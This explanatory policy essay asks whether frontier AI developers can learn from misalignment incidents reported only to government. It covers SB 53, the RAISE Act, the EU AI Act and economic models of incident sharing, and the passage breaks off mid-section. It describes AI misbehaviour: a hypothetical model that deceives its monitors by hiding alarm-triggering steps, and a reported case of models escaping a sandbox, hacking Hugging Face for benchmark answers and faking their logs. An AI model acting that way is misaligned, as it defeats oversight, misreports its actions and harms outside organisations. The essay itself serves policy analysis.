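# Can AI developers learn from misalignment incidents that are reported only to government?

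## What AI developers must report, to whom, and who may read it

Incident reporting means telling an outside body about an accident or dangerous failure so that someone can respond and others can avoid repeating it. Airlines and railways have done this for decades, but it is new for artificial intelligence (AI). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to report certain serious events to a state agency. Illinois has a similar law, as does New York, where it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes its own reporting duties. Under all of these laws, reports go to a government office, which shares little of what they contain.

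How much other developers can learn from incidents reported only to government depends on how the reporting rules are written. Suppose developer A trains a model by rewarding it for finishing long tasks without setting off any alarms, and later finds that this has taught the model to deceive its monitors by hiding the steps that would set them off. A reports this to the agency. Developer B uses the same training method and has not noticed a problem. What can B learn from A's report?

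### The terms

A and B are both *frontier developers*, the statutory term for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The event at A is a *misalignment incident*, meaning that an AI system's learned behaviour led it to act against what its developer or user intended, whether or not this caused harm. Ordinary software crashes and the theft of a model by outsiders are not misalignment incidents. If the deception could have caused harm but A caught it first, the event is also a *near miss*.

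*Vicarious learning* is improvement in one organisation that comes from the experience of others. To learn this way, a developer needs a *causal account*, a description of why a failure happened that is detailed enough for another organisation to look for the same cause. If a model deceived its monitors, for example, a causal account would explain which reward produced the behaviour and how the behaviour showed up in the logs, so that engineers at other companies would know where to look. A report that said only that the deception happened would not help them much.

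A reason to hide who reported an incident doesn't by itself justify hiding what happened. In *confidential reporting*, the recipient knows who reported but does not reveal it, and may or may not share the lessons. In *government-only reporting*, an agency receives the account and other developers do not. An agency could promise developer A confidentiality and still send developer B the account after *de-identification*, the removal of details that would show who reported or where the event happened. It could also announce that A had filed a report but refuse to release any of it.

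### One report under California's SB 53

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It leaves out the yearly third-party audits that SB 1047 would have required of the leading companies, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and legislators drew on the group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for the new bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

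The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. Only they can be fined for failing to report an incident, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek the fine.

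A must first decide whether its discovery is a *critical safety incident*, the legal category of event that triggers the duty to report. The category has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
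3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Nobody has died or been injured at A, and its discovery can qualify only as deception of the developer.

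If it does qualify, A has 15 days from the discovery to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Reports to Cal OES go through an online portal, and its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page says that developers and members of the public can file there confidentially.

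The report can be very short. The California Legislature asked for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It did not ask for the cause. If A's engineers trace the deception to the reward scheme two months later, A may amend its report but has no duty to. This could matter more to B than any secrecy clause, because the Office cannot pass on an explanation it never received.

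The Office must review the report. The Office or the Attorney General may then send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. Other developers are not among the recipients. B and the press cannot get the report through a records request either, because incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The statute does not forbid A from publishing its findings or calling B, and it sets no rule for what the Governor's office or a federal agency does with a report it receives. The account might therefore still reach B, but nobody is responsible for passing it on.

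Suppose instead that A decides its discovery falls short of a critical safety incident. The discovery would then most likely appear in the summaries that large developers must also send the Office of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Access to them is even tighter. The Office must restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and the risk summaries are not among the documents that the Office or the Attorney General may forward to other parts of government.

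B could presumably read the Office's annual reports, which go to the Legislature and the Governor, because the exemption from the records law does not mention them. The Office must write these reports starting on 1 January 2027, so the first is not yet due. Each must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the Office has reviewed. *Aggregation* means publishing counts or totals instead of accounts of single events. The Office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. B could not work out which training method to check from a count of, say, two deception cases reviewed in a year.

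B can also read the documents A must publish. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither document has to describe an incident. A may redact trade secrets from both, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow.

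### The reasons for secrecy

California's constitution requires legislators who restrict access to official records to state what interest the restriction protects. The Legislature did so in one sentence, which said the reports might contain details whose release could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". This security argument has some force, because a good description of how a model evaded its monitors also shows how to evade them, and the weakness may still be unfixed when the report arrives.

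Trade secrets are not part of that finding, but the act requires officials to weigh them before forwarding a report and limits the annual summary to protect them. B most needs to know which training method went wrong, but A would have good commercial reasons to call its training methods a trade secret.

The finding also does not mention candour, although a natural argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell an agency more if it keeps their reports private. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a version of this argument in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, where they say companies need clear norms to assure them that their confidential information will stay private. They also warn against rules that leave a company worse off for having looked hard for problems, and suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some of what they report. They add that where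 disclosure is voluntary, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

These arguments mostly concern disclosure to the public. They do not settle whether the Office could show B a de-identified account under a promise of secrecy. The Legislature made no finding on that point, most likely because it expected government to be the reader of incident reports. Its stated purpose for the reports is to keep public authorities "promptly informed" so that government can monitor, assess and respond. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describe the purpose in nearly the same terms. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the act as a way of generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. In all these accounts,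 the state is meant to do the learning, so B's lack of access to A's report looks more like an omission than a considered judgement that B should not see it.

### What the deception category may miss

Most misalignment incidents reach the agency only if they fit the deception category, since the other three categories require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The deception category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it does not count if it happened in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

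Arnold and Llerena applied this wording to the best-known case of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment to look for the answers to a benchmark and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident.

It was unclear whether the models had used deception. They got past their restrictions and then tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But one could also describe this as using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they had done.

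Arnold and Llerena thought the event probably still qualified despite the exclusion for evaluations, because the test measured skill at hacking inside a closed environment and its designers had not set out to elicit an attack on a real company. The Californian broadcaster KQED read the exclusion more broadly, reporting in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the act expressly leaves out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the act's text better, since "this behavior" can only refer to the deception.

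The hardest condition to meet, in their view, was materially increased catastrophic risk. The hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It showed that the models could mount a cyberattack on their own, but most improvements in capability raise the possible consequences of a model's actions, and the act does not make every improvement reportable.

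California's officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that found the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. This fairly direct evidence of deception became public only after the Office had given its view. It is unclear whether the Office would have decided differently if it had had the logs, given how much weight the catastrophic-risk condition carries.

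The sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's more general complaint that, under the present wording, a company must establish whether an event involved deception, or points to a larger danger, before it has any duty to report. Often it cannot know until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Loss of control and deception would be reportable even if no harm followed.

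However, a spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that the act was not meant to oblige AI companies to report "every cybersecurity incident", and an agency that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. Arnold and Llerena answer that a four-item report takes a company very little work, so the category can be wide, and that periodic reports would be enough for all but the most serious events. But if the state also asked for causal accounts, which B needs, each report would take more work and the case for a narrow category would be stronger.

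A's discovery fits the category better than the Hugging Face hack does, because the category explicitly covers deceiving monitors. But A has two defensible reasons not to report it. First, a model that conceals shortcuts in routine programming work may not demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk, however worrying the behaviour. Second, A may have found the deception by running a test designed to provoke it. Behaviour that appears only in such a test is excluded from reporting, even if it reveals a tendency that came from ordinary training and that B's model shares. The exclusion makes sense as a way to avoid penalising companies for testing. But these tests are one of the likelier ways to discover this kind of problem, and the exclusion keeps their findings from the agency.

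The number of reports the Office has received is not public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed was broader. According to the National Law Review, its reportable events included the escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An event counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A spokesman for the bill's author told the Public Press that this could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". A's near miss was a failure of monitoring, so it would have had a good chance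 of qualifying.

Amendments then replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and requires reports to contain the same four items, which the insurance publisher IRMI lists.

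New York still differs in its timing and in the powers of its regulator. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights that developers have 72 hours to report, where California allows 15 days. The clock starts when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will send state leaders an anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2028. The office's power to make rules could help B. It can require follow-up reports after an incident, which could supply the causal accounts that the initial filing lacks, and MultiState notes that it may also consider further publication requirements. New York could in principle open a route from A to B without a new statute, whereas California's act gives the Office of Emergency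 Services no comparable power over what a report contains.

Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident the same way as the other two states. Arnold and Llerena criticise some of the state laws for restricting what officials may do with companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. In Illinois, for example, they say such material could sit "locked away in a state agency". They want governments to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

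The European Union asks for much more detail. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must tell the European Commission's AI Office about any serious incident without undue delay. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, covering the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. This comes close to a causal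 account, and no American state requires anything similar in an initial report.

The AI Act is narrower in another respect, because it defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, directly or indirectly, and has no separate category for deception. A's near miss would probably fall outside that definition. Access to reports is no wider than in California. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to keep what they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A regulator in Washington or London might therefore read A's analysis even though B, in the same city as A, could not.

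| Scheme | Who receives the report | Who else in government may read it | What another developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services, from 2027 | State leaders receive an anonymised yearly report | Potentially that yearly report, from 2028; more if the office makes rules on publication |
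| Illinois, SB 315 | State agency | Limits on sharing assessments of internal use, according to Arnold and Llerena | No route that Arnold and Llerena identify |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement | No access to the report, which Article 78 keeps confidential |

### Proposals for a federal law

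As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that several serious proposals were "taking shape in Congress" and urged members to pass something before they adjourned. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, including "clear incident-reporting rules" and a duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour.

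OpenAI's most specific request was for notice to victims. If a model in development or testing bypasses another organisation's security controls without authorisation, and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information there, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. Hugging Face would have benefited from such a rule, but B would benefit only if A's model had broken into B's systems. For other serious incidents, OpenAI supported reporting to the federal government, but said it was still working out which incidents the duty should cover and what it should require.

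The request drew some suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on the list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, an executive at AI Squared, made a similar objection to OpenAI's request in August that California strengthen SB 53. He saw a possible "moat" around established firms but thought the protections might still be necessary (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The argument about the burden on smaller companies is stronger against continuous monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than against reporting what the monitoring finds.

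A federal law could also reduce the incident reporting that California receives. State law allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal rules then counts as complying with California's, even if the federal rules don't require any reports to the state. Whatever Congress decides about who may read the reports could therefore apply nationwide.

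California may move first. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The headline proposals would increase what developers have to tell the state, but they do not include a way for the state to pass that information to other developers.

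## Theory: what an industry loses when failures are hidden

Developer B never hears about A's failure, but it still judges the training method they both use by watching other companies. If the companies where the method went wrong keep quiet, B sees mostly the method's successes and thinks it is safer than it is.

### Judging a practice by its survivors

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, called this problem the undersampling of failure. Observers see only the organisations that survived, and the business press concentrates on the most successful of those. Denrell showed that a risky practice can look beneficial in such a sample even if it has no effect on average performance.

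Denrell told Krakovsky (2004), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting through early failures and for winning support for ideas that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would take the same qualities. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, while cautious ones end near the average, so a sample that leaves out the disasters makes risk look like a cause of success.

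Suppose ten developers adopt a new reward scheme and ten others keep an older one. Six of the adopters finish their models sooner and gain $20 million each. The other four end up with models that deceive their monitors, and each loses $30 million on retraining. The gains and losses both total $120 million, so adopters gain nothing on average, the same as the developers who kept the older scheme. But if the four failures are hidden, outsiders compare six adopters who each gained $20 million with ten developers who gained nothing, and they put the new scheme's failure rate at zero in six instead of four in ten.

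They might be quite confident about it. If the true rate is 40%, the chance of seeing no failures in a fair sample of six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. An outsider who assumed the six were a fair sample would therefore have reasonable statistical grounds for rejecting the true rate of 40%.

The problem is arguably worse in frontier AI. A careful observer can notice that a bankrupt company is missing, but a developer that hides a misalignment incident stays in business and releases the retrained model. B then counts ten successes out of ten, with no company missing. B could still guess that some failures are hidden and adjust for them. Denrell told Krakovsky that statistical techniques could correct for missing data if that were the only difficulty. But people also judge decisions by their outcomes, and describe the same behaviour as visionary in a company that succeeded and reckless in one that failed.

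Even a bare count from a government agency would help. If the agency announced four incidents among the twenty developers, B would at least know that failures happen. But B would estimate the risk at 20% for every developer, which is half the true rate for the new scheme and far too high for the old one. A count broken down by training method would give B the right rates without explaining what caused any of the incidents. With so few frontier developers, though, the breakdown might also reveal which ones had the incidents.

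Competition alone may not remove a bad practice, even in the long run. Vermeulen's *How Bad Practice Prevails* presents a model in which a practice spreads through an industry even though it lowers its adopters' chances of survival. In another model, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that the average skill of surviving firms can rise at first and later fall as selection continues. Both models concern failures that kill companies. A misalignment incident caught inside a rich developer is unlikely to do that, so competition would put even less pressure on the practice that caused it.

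### Why a developer keeps a lesson to itself

If one developer tells another what went wrong, any harm from the disclosure falls on the first, while the second gets most of the benefit. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers have the fullest data on their own incidents but poor incentives to share what they find.

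Economists studied this problem in computer security well before it came up in AI. A security breach usually involves an attacker, unlike a misalignment incident, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes the two fields' incentives as potentially similar in structure.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security, and firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns. Firm 1's probability of a breach, P₁, falls with its own spending and with θ₂x₂, the part of firm 2's effort that reaches it. If a breach would cost it L₁, firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimise

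P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

and firm 2 does the same with the numbers swapped.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $10 million alone, and an enforceable agreement makes both share half their information. Each then spends $6.67 million and receives half that amount, $3.33 million, in protection from its partner. Each firm's protection still totals $10 million, so both are as safe as before while spending a third less.

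If firm 1 breaks the agreement by not sharing, firm 2 must go back to spending $10 million. Firm 1 still receives half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only $5 million. The table shows the spending in each case, with the level of security held constant.

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | Each spends $6.67m | Firm 1 spends $10m, firm 2 $5m |
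| Firm 1 shares nothing | Firm 1 spends $5m, firm 2 $10m | Each spends $10m |

Each firm does best by keeping quiet while the other talks. Gordon and colleagues concluded that if firms choose freely, the only equilibrium is for nobody to share. (In this example, a firm whose partner is already silent spends $10 million either way, so an engineer's afternoon spent writing up the incident would be enough to tip the decision.)

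The model behind this result leaves out the obvious obstacles to sharing. Neither firm gains customers when the other suffers a breach, and admitting a breach doesn't damage a firm's reputation. Sharing hurts a firm only because its better-informed partner then spends less on security and so has less information to share in return.

That reaction can also make a firm less safe. In the model, enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total costs. But in one numerical example it raised the probability of a breach from about 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cut its own spending by more than the shared information made up for. Similarly, B might run fewer tests of its own after hearing from A, which would be a mistake if A had found only one of several ways to fool a monitor.

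Gordon and colleagues had little evidence, but it fitted their pessimism. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said it told an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), one of the industry bodies the US government had encouraged for sharing such information.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model two firms that sell competing products. The firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. If a firm shares, news of its breaches may leak and drive customers away. Such leaks were a real concern at the time. In 2003, a security company broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, because it believed that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to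 third parties. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that customers trust a firm more if they know it is learning from a competitor's experience. Whether the firms share anything depends on this effect, because they share nothing if sharing lowers demand instead.

When sharing is profitable, it is more profitable for close competitors and for large firms. If firm A's information makes firm B's product more attractive, B can raise its price, which lets A raise its own. Large firms gain more because they spread the benefit over more sales. Frontier developers are mostly large and sell similar products, so on this model they should be fairly willing to share. It is much less clear that the model's assumption about customers holds for them. A corporate customer might be reassured that A and B share information about deceptive models, or might decide that neither company's model is safe to use.

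Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms become less willing to share when the information lowers a rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then undercut them. A warning about a reward scheme would mostly save B the one-off cost of a bad training run, but a cheaper way to monitor every request would save B money on each sale, so A has more reason to keep that to itself. Even in the favourable cases, firms share less than an industry association would choose for them, which is itself less than is best for the public.

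*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a further problem, which arises when laboratories are racing each other. In the model, a laboratory that warns others about a dangerous capability also reveals its own progress, which may lead a rival to bring forward its next investment. The most advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. Subsidising reporting produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce how often this happens.

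This is a good argument for keeping some reports from B in particular, especially reports about what a model can do. An account of A's incident mainly shows B what to avoid, though it may also reveal something about A's methods.

### An expression for lessons learned

Hidden failures mislead B, but forcing A to publish everything may mean that A reports less. A simple expression puts the two effects together:

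**lessons learned = incidents × share reported × share of the causal account kept × share of peers who receive it and act**

One "lesson" here is a complete causal account of a failure that every other developer receives and acts on. Half an account that everyone acts on counts as half a lesson, as does a full account that half of them act on. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research on what organisations need to learn from failure, and groups it under the three headings in its title. Reporting rules mainly provide the opportunity. Whether a developer acts on an account also depends on whether its managers want to and its engineers know how to. Accident records from rail, coal mining and spaceflight give some measure of how much organisations learn from others' accidents.

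All the values below are invented, for an industry with 20 misalignment incidents a year.

| Reporting | Share reported | Share of account kept | Share of peers who receive it and act | Lessons per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, developer named | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Government-only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| De-identified, sent to other developers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The low figures for public reporting are based on the assumption that companies protect themselves. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress information. According to HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, critics of deadlines for publicly disclosing cyberattacks worry that firms will manipulate what they say about an incident to delay disclosure.

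The table gives de-identified reporting lower values than public reporting in both of the later columns because de-identification removes some of the account and B cannot contact an unnamed developer with questions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still recommends anonymised incident sharing and an ISAC-like body for AI. In discussing models of AI risk, the workshop participants thought that structural information may often be more useful than exact parameter values, which are more sensitive and transfer less well. If the same is true of incidents, a de-identified account could keep more than the 40% assumed here.

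With these numbers, de-identified reporting produces at least as much learning as public reporting if it keeps at least 24% of the causal account, because 20 × 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 1.2. If it keeps 40%, it matches public reporting when developers report 30% of incidents. In general, if de-identification multiplies the number of reports by m, it can lose up to 1 − 1/m of the learning from each report and still match public reporting. Here m is 2.5, so it can lose up to 60%.

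The case for hiding developers' names therefore depends on how many more reports doing so brings in. Suppose a law with effective penalties made developers report half of all incidents whether or not their names were published. Public reporting would then produce 3.0 lessons and de-identified reporting 2.0. The best evidence on how much confidentiality increases reporting comes from aviation, rail and nuclear power.

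### When only the agency reads the report

Government-only reporting scores zero even though it has the best values in the table's first two columns. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the broader point that collecting incident reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk.

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models almost exactly this arrangement. Two firms depend on each other's security, so a breach at one can spread to the other, and the law requires both to report breaches to an authority. A variable b, between 0 and 1, represents how well the authority passes on what it learns. When one firm reports, the other's exposure to it falls by a proportion b × (1 − ε), where ε is the share of breaches that firms fail to detect in their own systems. If b is zero, reporting does nothing for the other firm,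 although the firm that reported still has to do the paperwork and face any bad publicity.

Their model also explains why a company might ignore the law. Let q be a company's cost of disclosing a breach, and S the penalty for concealing one. A company that conceals a breach pays q + S if an audit catches it and nothing otherwise, so it reports only if the probability of an audit is at least q / (q + S). With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and an invented disclosure cost of $4 million, the state would need an 80% chance of catching the company, which is unlikely without regular audits. If confidentiality cut the disclosure cost to $250,000, a 20% chance would be enough.

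Audits cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assumed that firms miss 20% of breaches, an assumption they considered optimistic. Developers may well miss a larger share of incidents in which a model deliberately hides what it is doing.

Confidentiality may bring the agency more reports, but whether anyone else benefits depends on what the agency does with them. In the invented example, it receives 12 reports, equivalent to 9.6 complete accounts. If it got just one developer in eight to act on them, government-only reporting would produce 1.2 lessons, the same as public reporting. To match the de-identified scheme, it would need about one developer in five to act.

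A public *warning* is probably the quickest way to do this. The agency could, without mentioning A, advise developers to look for hidden steps in models whose rewards penalise alarms. But warnings lose detail, and agencies do not issue one for every report. If the agency warned about a quarter of the reports, kept 40% of the causal account in each warning and persuaded half the developers to act, the result would be 0.6 lessons a year.

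*Rules* can bind developers that ignore warnings. An agency could require every developer to test for concealment before using a reward scheme like A's, and B would have to run the test even if it had never heard of the incident. But rules take time to write, and an agency that has misunderstood one failure could impose a useless test on the whole industry.

The agency could also use A's report to guide its inspections and search B's logs for the same pattern. It would need legal powers and staff who understand the systems, but this would reveal very little about A. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis, whereas regulators can apply rigorous and comparable methods to all of them. An agency with several reports might therefore find a cause that no single developer had identified.

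According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, incident reporting would help regulators and industry coordinate their responses. Industry could take part only if the Office of Emergency Services used at least one of these methods or sent out the incident reports themselves.

### Leaks, repeated failures and wrong lessons

The estimate of zero lessons from government-only reporting is too low, because some information leaks. Engineers change jobs, suppliers work for several developers, and researchers publish papers about problems they first met at work. If one incident in ten leaked, with 30% of its causal account, and half the developers acted on what they heard, that would add 0.3 lessons a year. Gordon and colleagues left such informal sharing out of their model, and thought it useful but "unpredictable and ephemeral". It also favours companies with the right contacts, which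 B may not have.

More seriously, the expression treats every incident as a new lesson. Suppose the 20 incidents come from only four causes, with five incidents each, and one report is enough to teach the industry about a cause. At public reporting's rate of 20%, the chance that at least one of the five gets reported is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. At de-identified reporting's rate of 50%, it is 97%. Public reporting then yields 0.81 lessons and de-identified reporting 0.78, so the advantage of hiding names disappears. When failures repeat, the quality of each account matters more relative to how many developers report.

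The expression also assumes that every part of the account is equally useful to B, which may not be true. If the 60% that de-identification removes includes the reward scheme, the remaining 40% could be worthless to B. If it removes only dates, product names and model size, B may lose almost nothing.

Finally, the lesson may be wrong. Dahlin and colleagues use the term *spurious failure* for a bad outcome that follows a sound process, and *spurious success* for a good outcome that follows a faulty one. If A had installed a new monitoring tool in the same week that it changed its rewards, and the published account wrongly blamed the tool, developers that removed the tool would be less safe than if A had said nothing. If a quarter of the lessons were wrong and each did as much harm as a correct one did good, the net benefit of public reporting would fall from 1.2 lessons to 0.6. If half were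 wrong, it would be zero.

Even with an accurate account of A's incident, B would not know how often the reward scheme fails. B would need to know how many developers had used it without trouble, which incident reports do not record. Some of those developers may only seem to have avoided trouble, because their models hide their steps so well that nobody has noticed.

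## Accident statistics from rail, coal mining and spaceflight

A company gains from another company's incident report only if it changes what it does in response. Governments have recorded accidents in older industries for decades, so researchers can check whether companies in those industries learn from one another's accidents. If railroads do, a railroad should have fewer crashes after a year in which other railroads had many.

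### The regression behind the studies

Most researchers in this field use a version of the same *regression*, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. For organisation *i* in year *t*, it looks like this:

**accidentsᵢₜ = α + β × ownᵢₜ + γ × othersᵢₜ + δ × activityᵢₜ + controls + error**

The outcome can be the number of accidents, their cost, or whether a particular rocket launch failed. "Own" is the number of failures the organisation has had so far, "others" is the number at all other organisations, and "activity" is its experience of ordinary operation, such as miles run or successful launches. The constant α sets the starting level. The other coefficients have these meanings:

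- β measures direct learning. If β is −0.1, an organisation has 0.1 fewer accidents a year for each failure in its own past.
- γ measures vicarious learning, the change that goes with one more failure somewhere else.
- δ measures what an organisation gains from practice, whether or not anything goes wrong.

B is interested in γ. A can learn from its own incident even if the report is kept secret, so a large β is not an argument for or against sharing.

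Researchers normally give older failures less weight. They multiply each one by λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each year after the first. With λ at 0.8, accidents one, two and three years ago add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 instead of 3. Researchers can use the value of λ that best fits the data to estimate how much of a lesson is retained from one year to the next.

The controls are meant to rule out other reasons for a change in the number of accidents. For example, a railroad that sells half its track will have fewer crashes even if it has learned nothing, and a large mine will have more accidents than a small one that is equally careful.

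Vicarious learning is harder to isolate than direct learning. Suppose an industry had 100 accidents last year, three of them at one railroad and five at another. The first railroad could learn from 97 accidents elsewhere and the second from 95, which is almost the same number. If better brakes then improve safety everywhere, the improvement can easily be mistaken for vicarious learning in a regression. A separate control for each calendar year would remove the effect of the brakes, but also nearly all of the vicarious effect. One solution is to test whether some organisations respond more than others to the same accidents.

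### Railroads that fell short of their targets

In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied US Class 1 freight railroads, the largest in the country, from 1975 to 2001. They related each railroad's accident cost per operating mile to the logarithms of its operating experience and accident experience, so going from 10 accidents to 20 was treated as the same increase as going from 100 to 200.

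They also looked at how far each railroad's accident rate was from its *aspiration level*, roughly the rate it would consider acceptable. In the theory they drew on, companies judge themselves against their own past and against their peers. The further a railroad was from its aspiration level, the less it benefited from its own experience and the more it benefited from other railroads' operations and accidents. In the regression above, β would then move towards zero and γ away from zero as the distance grows.

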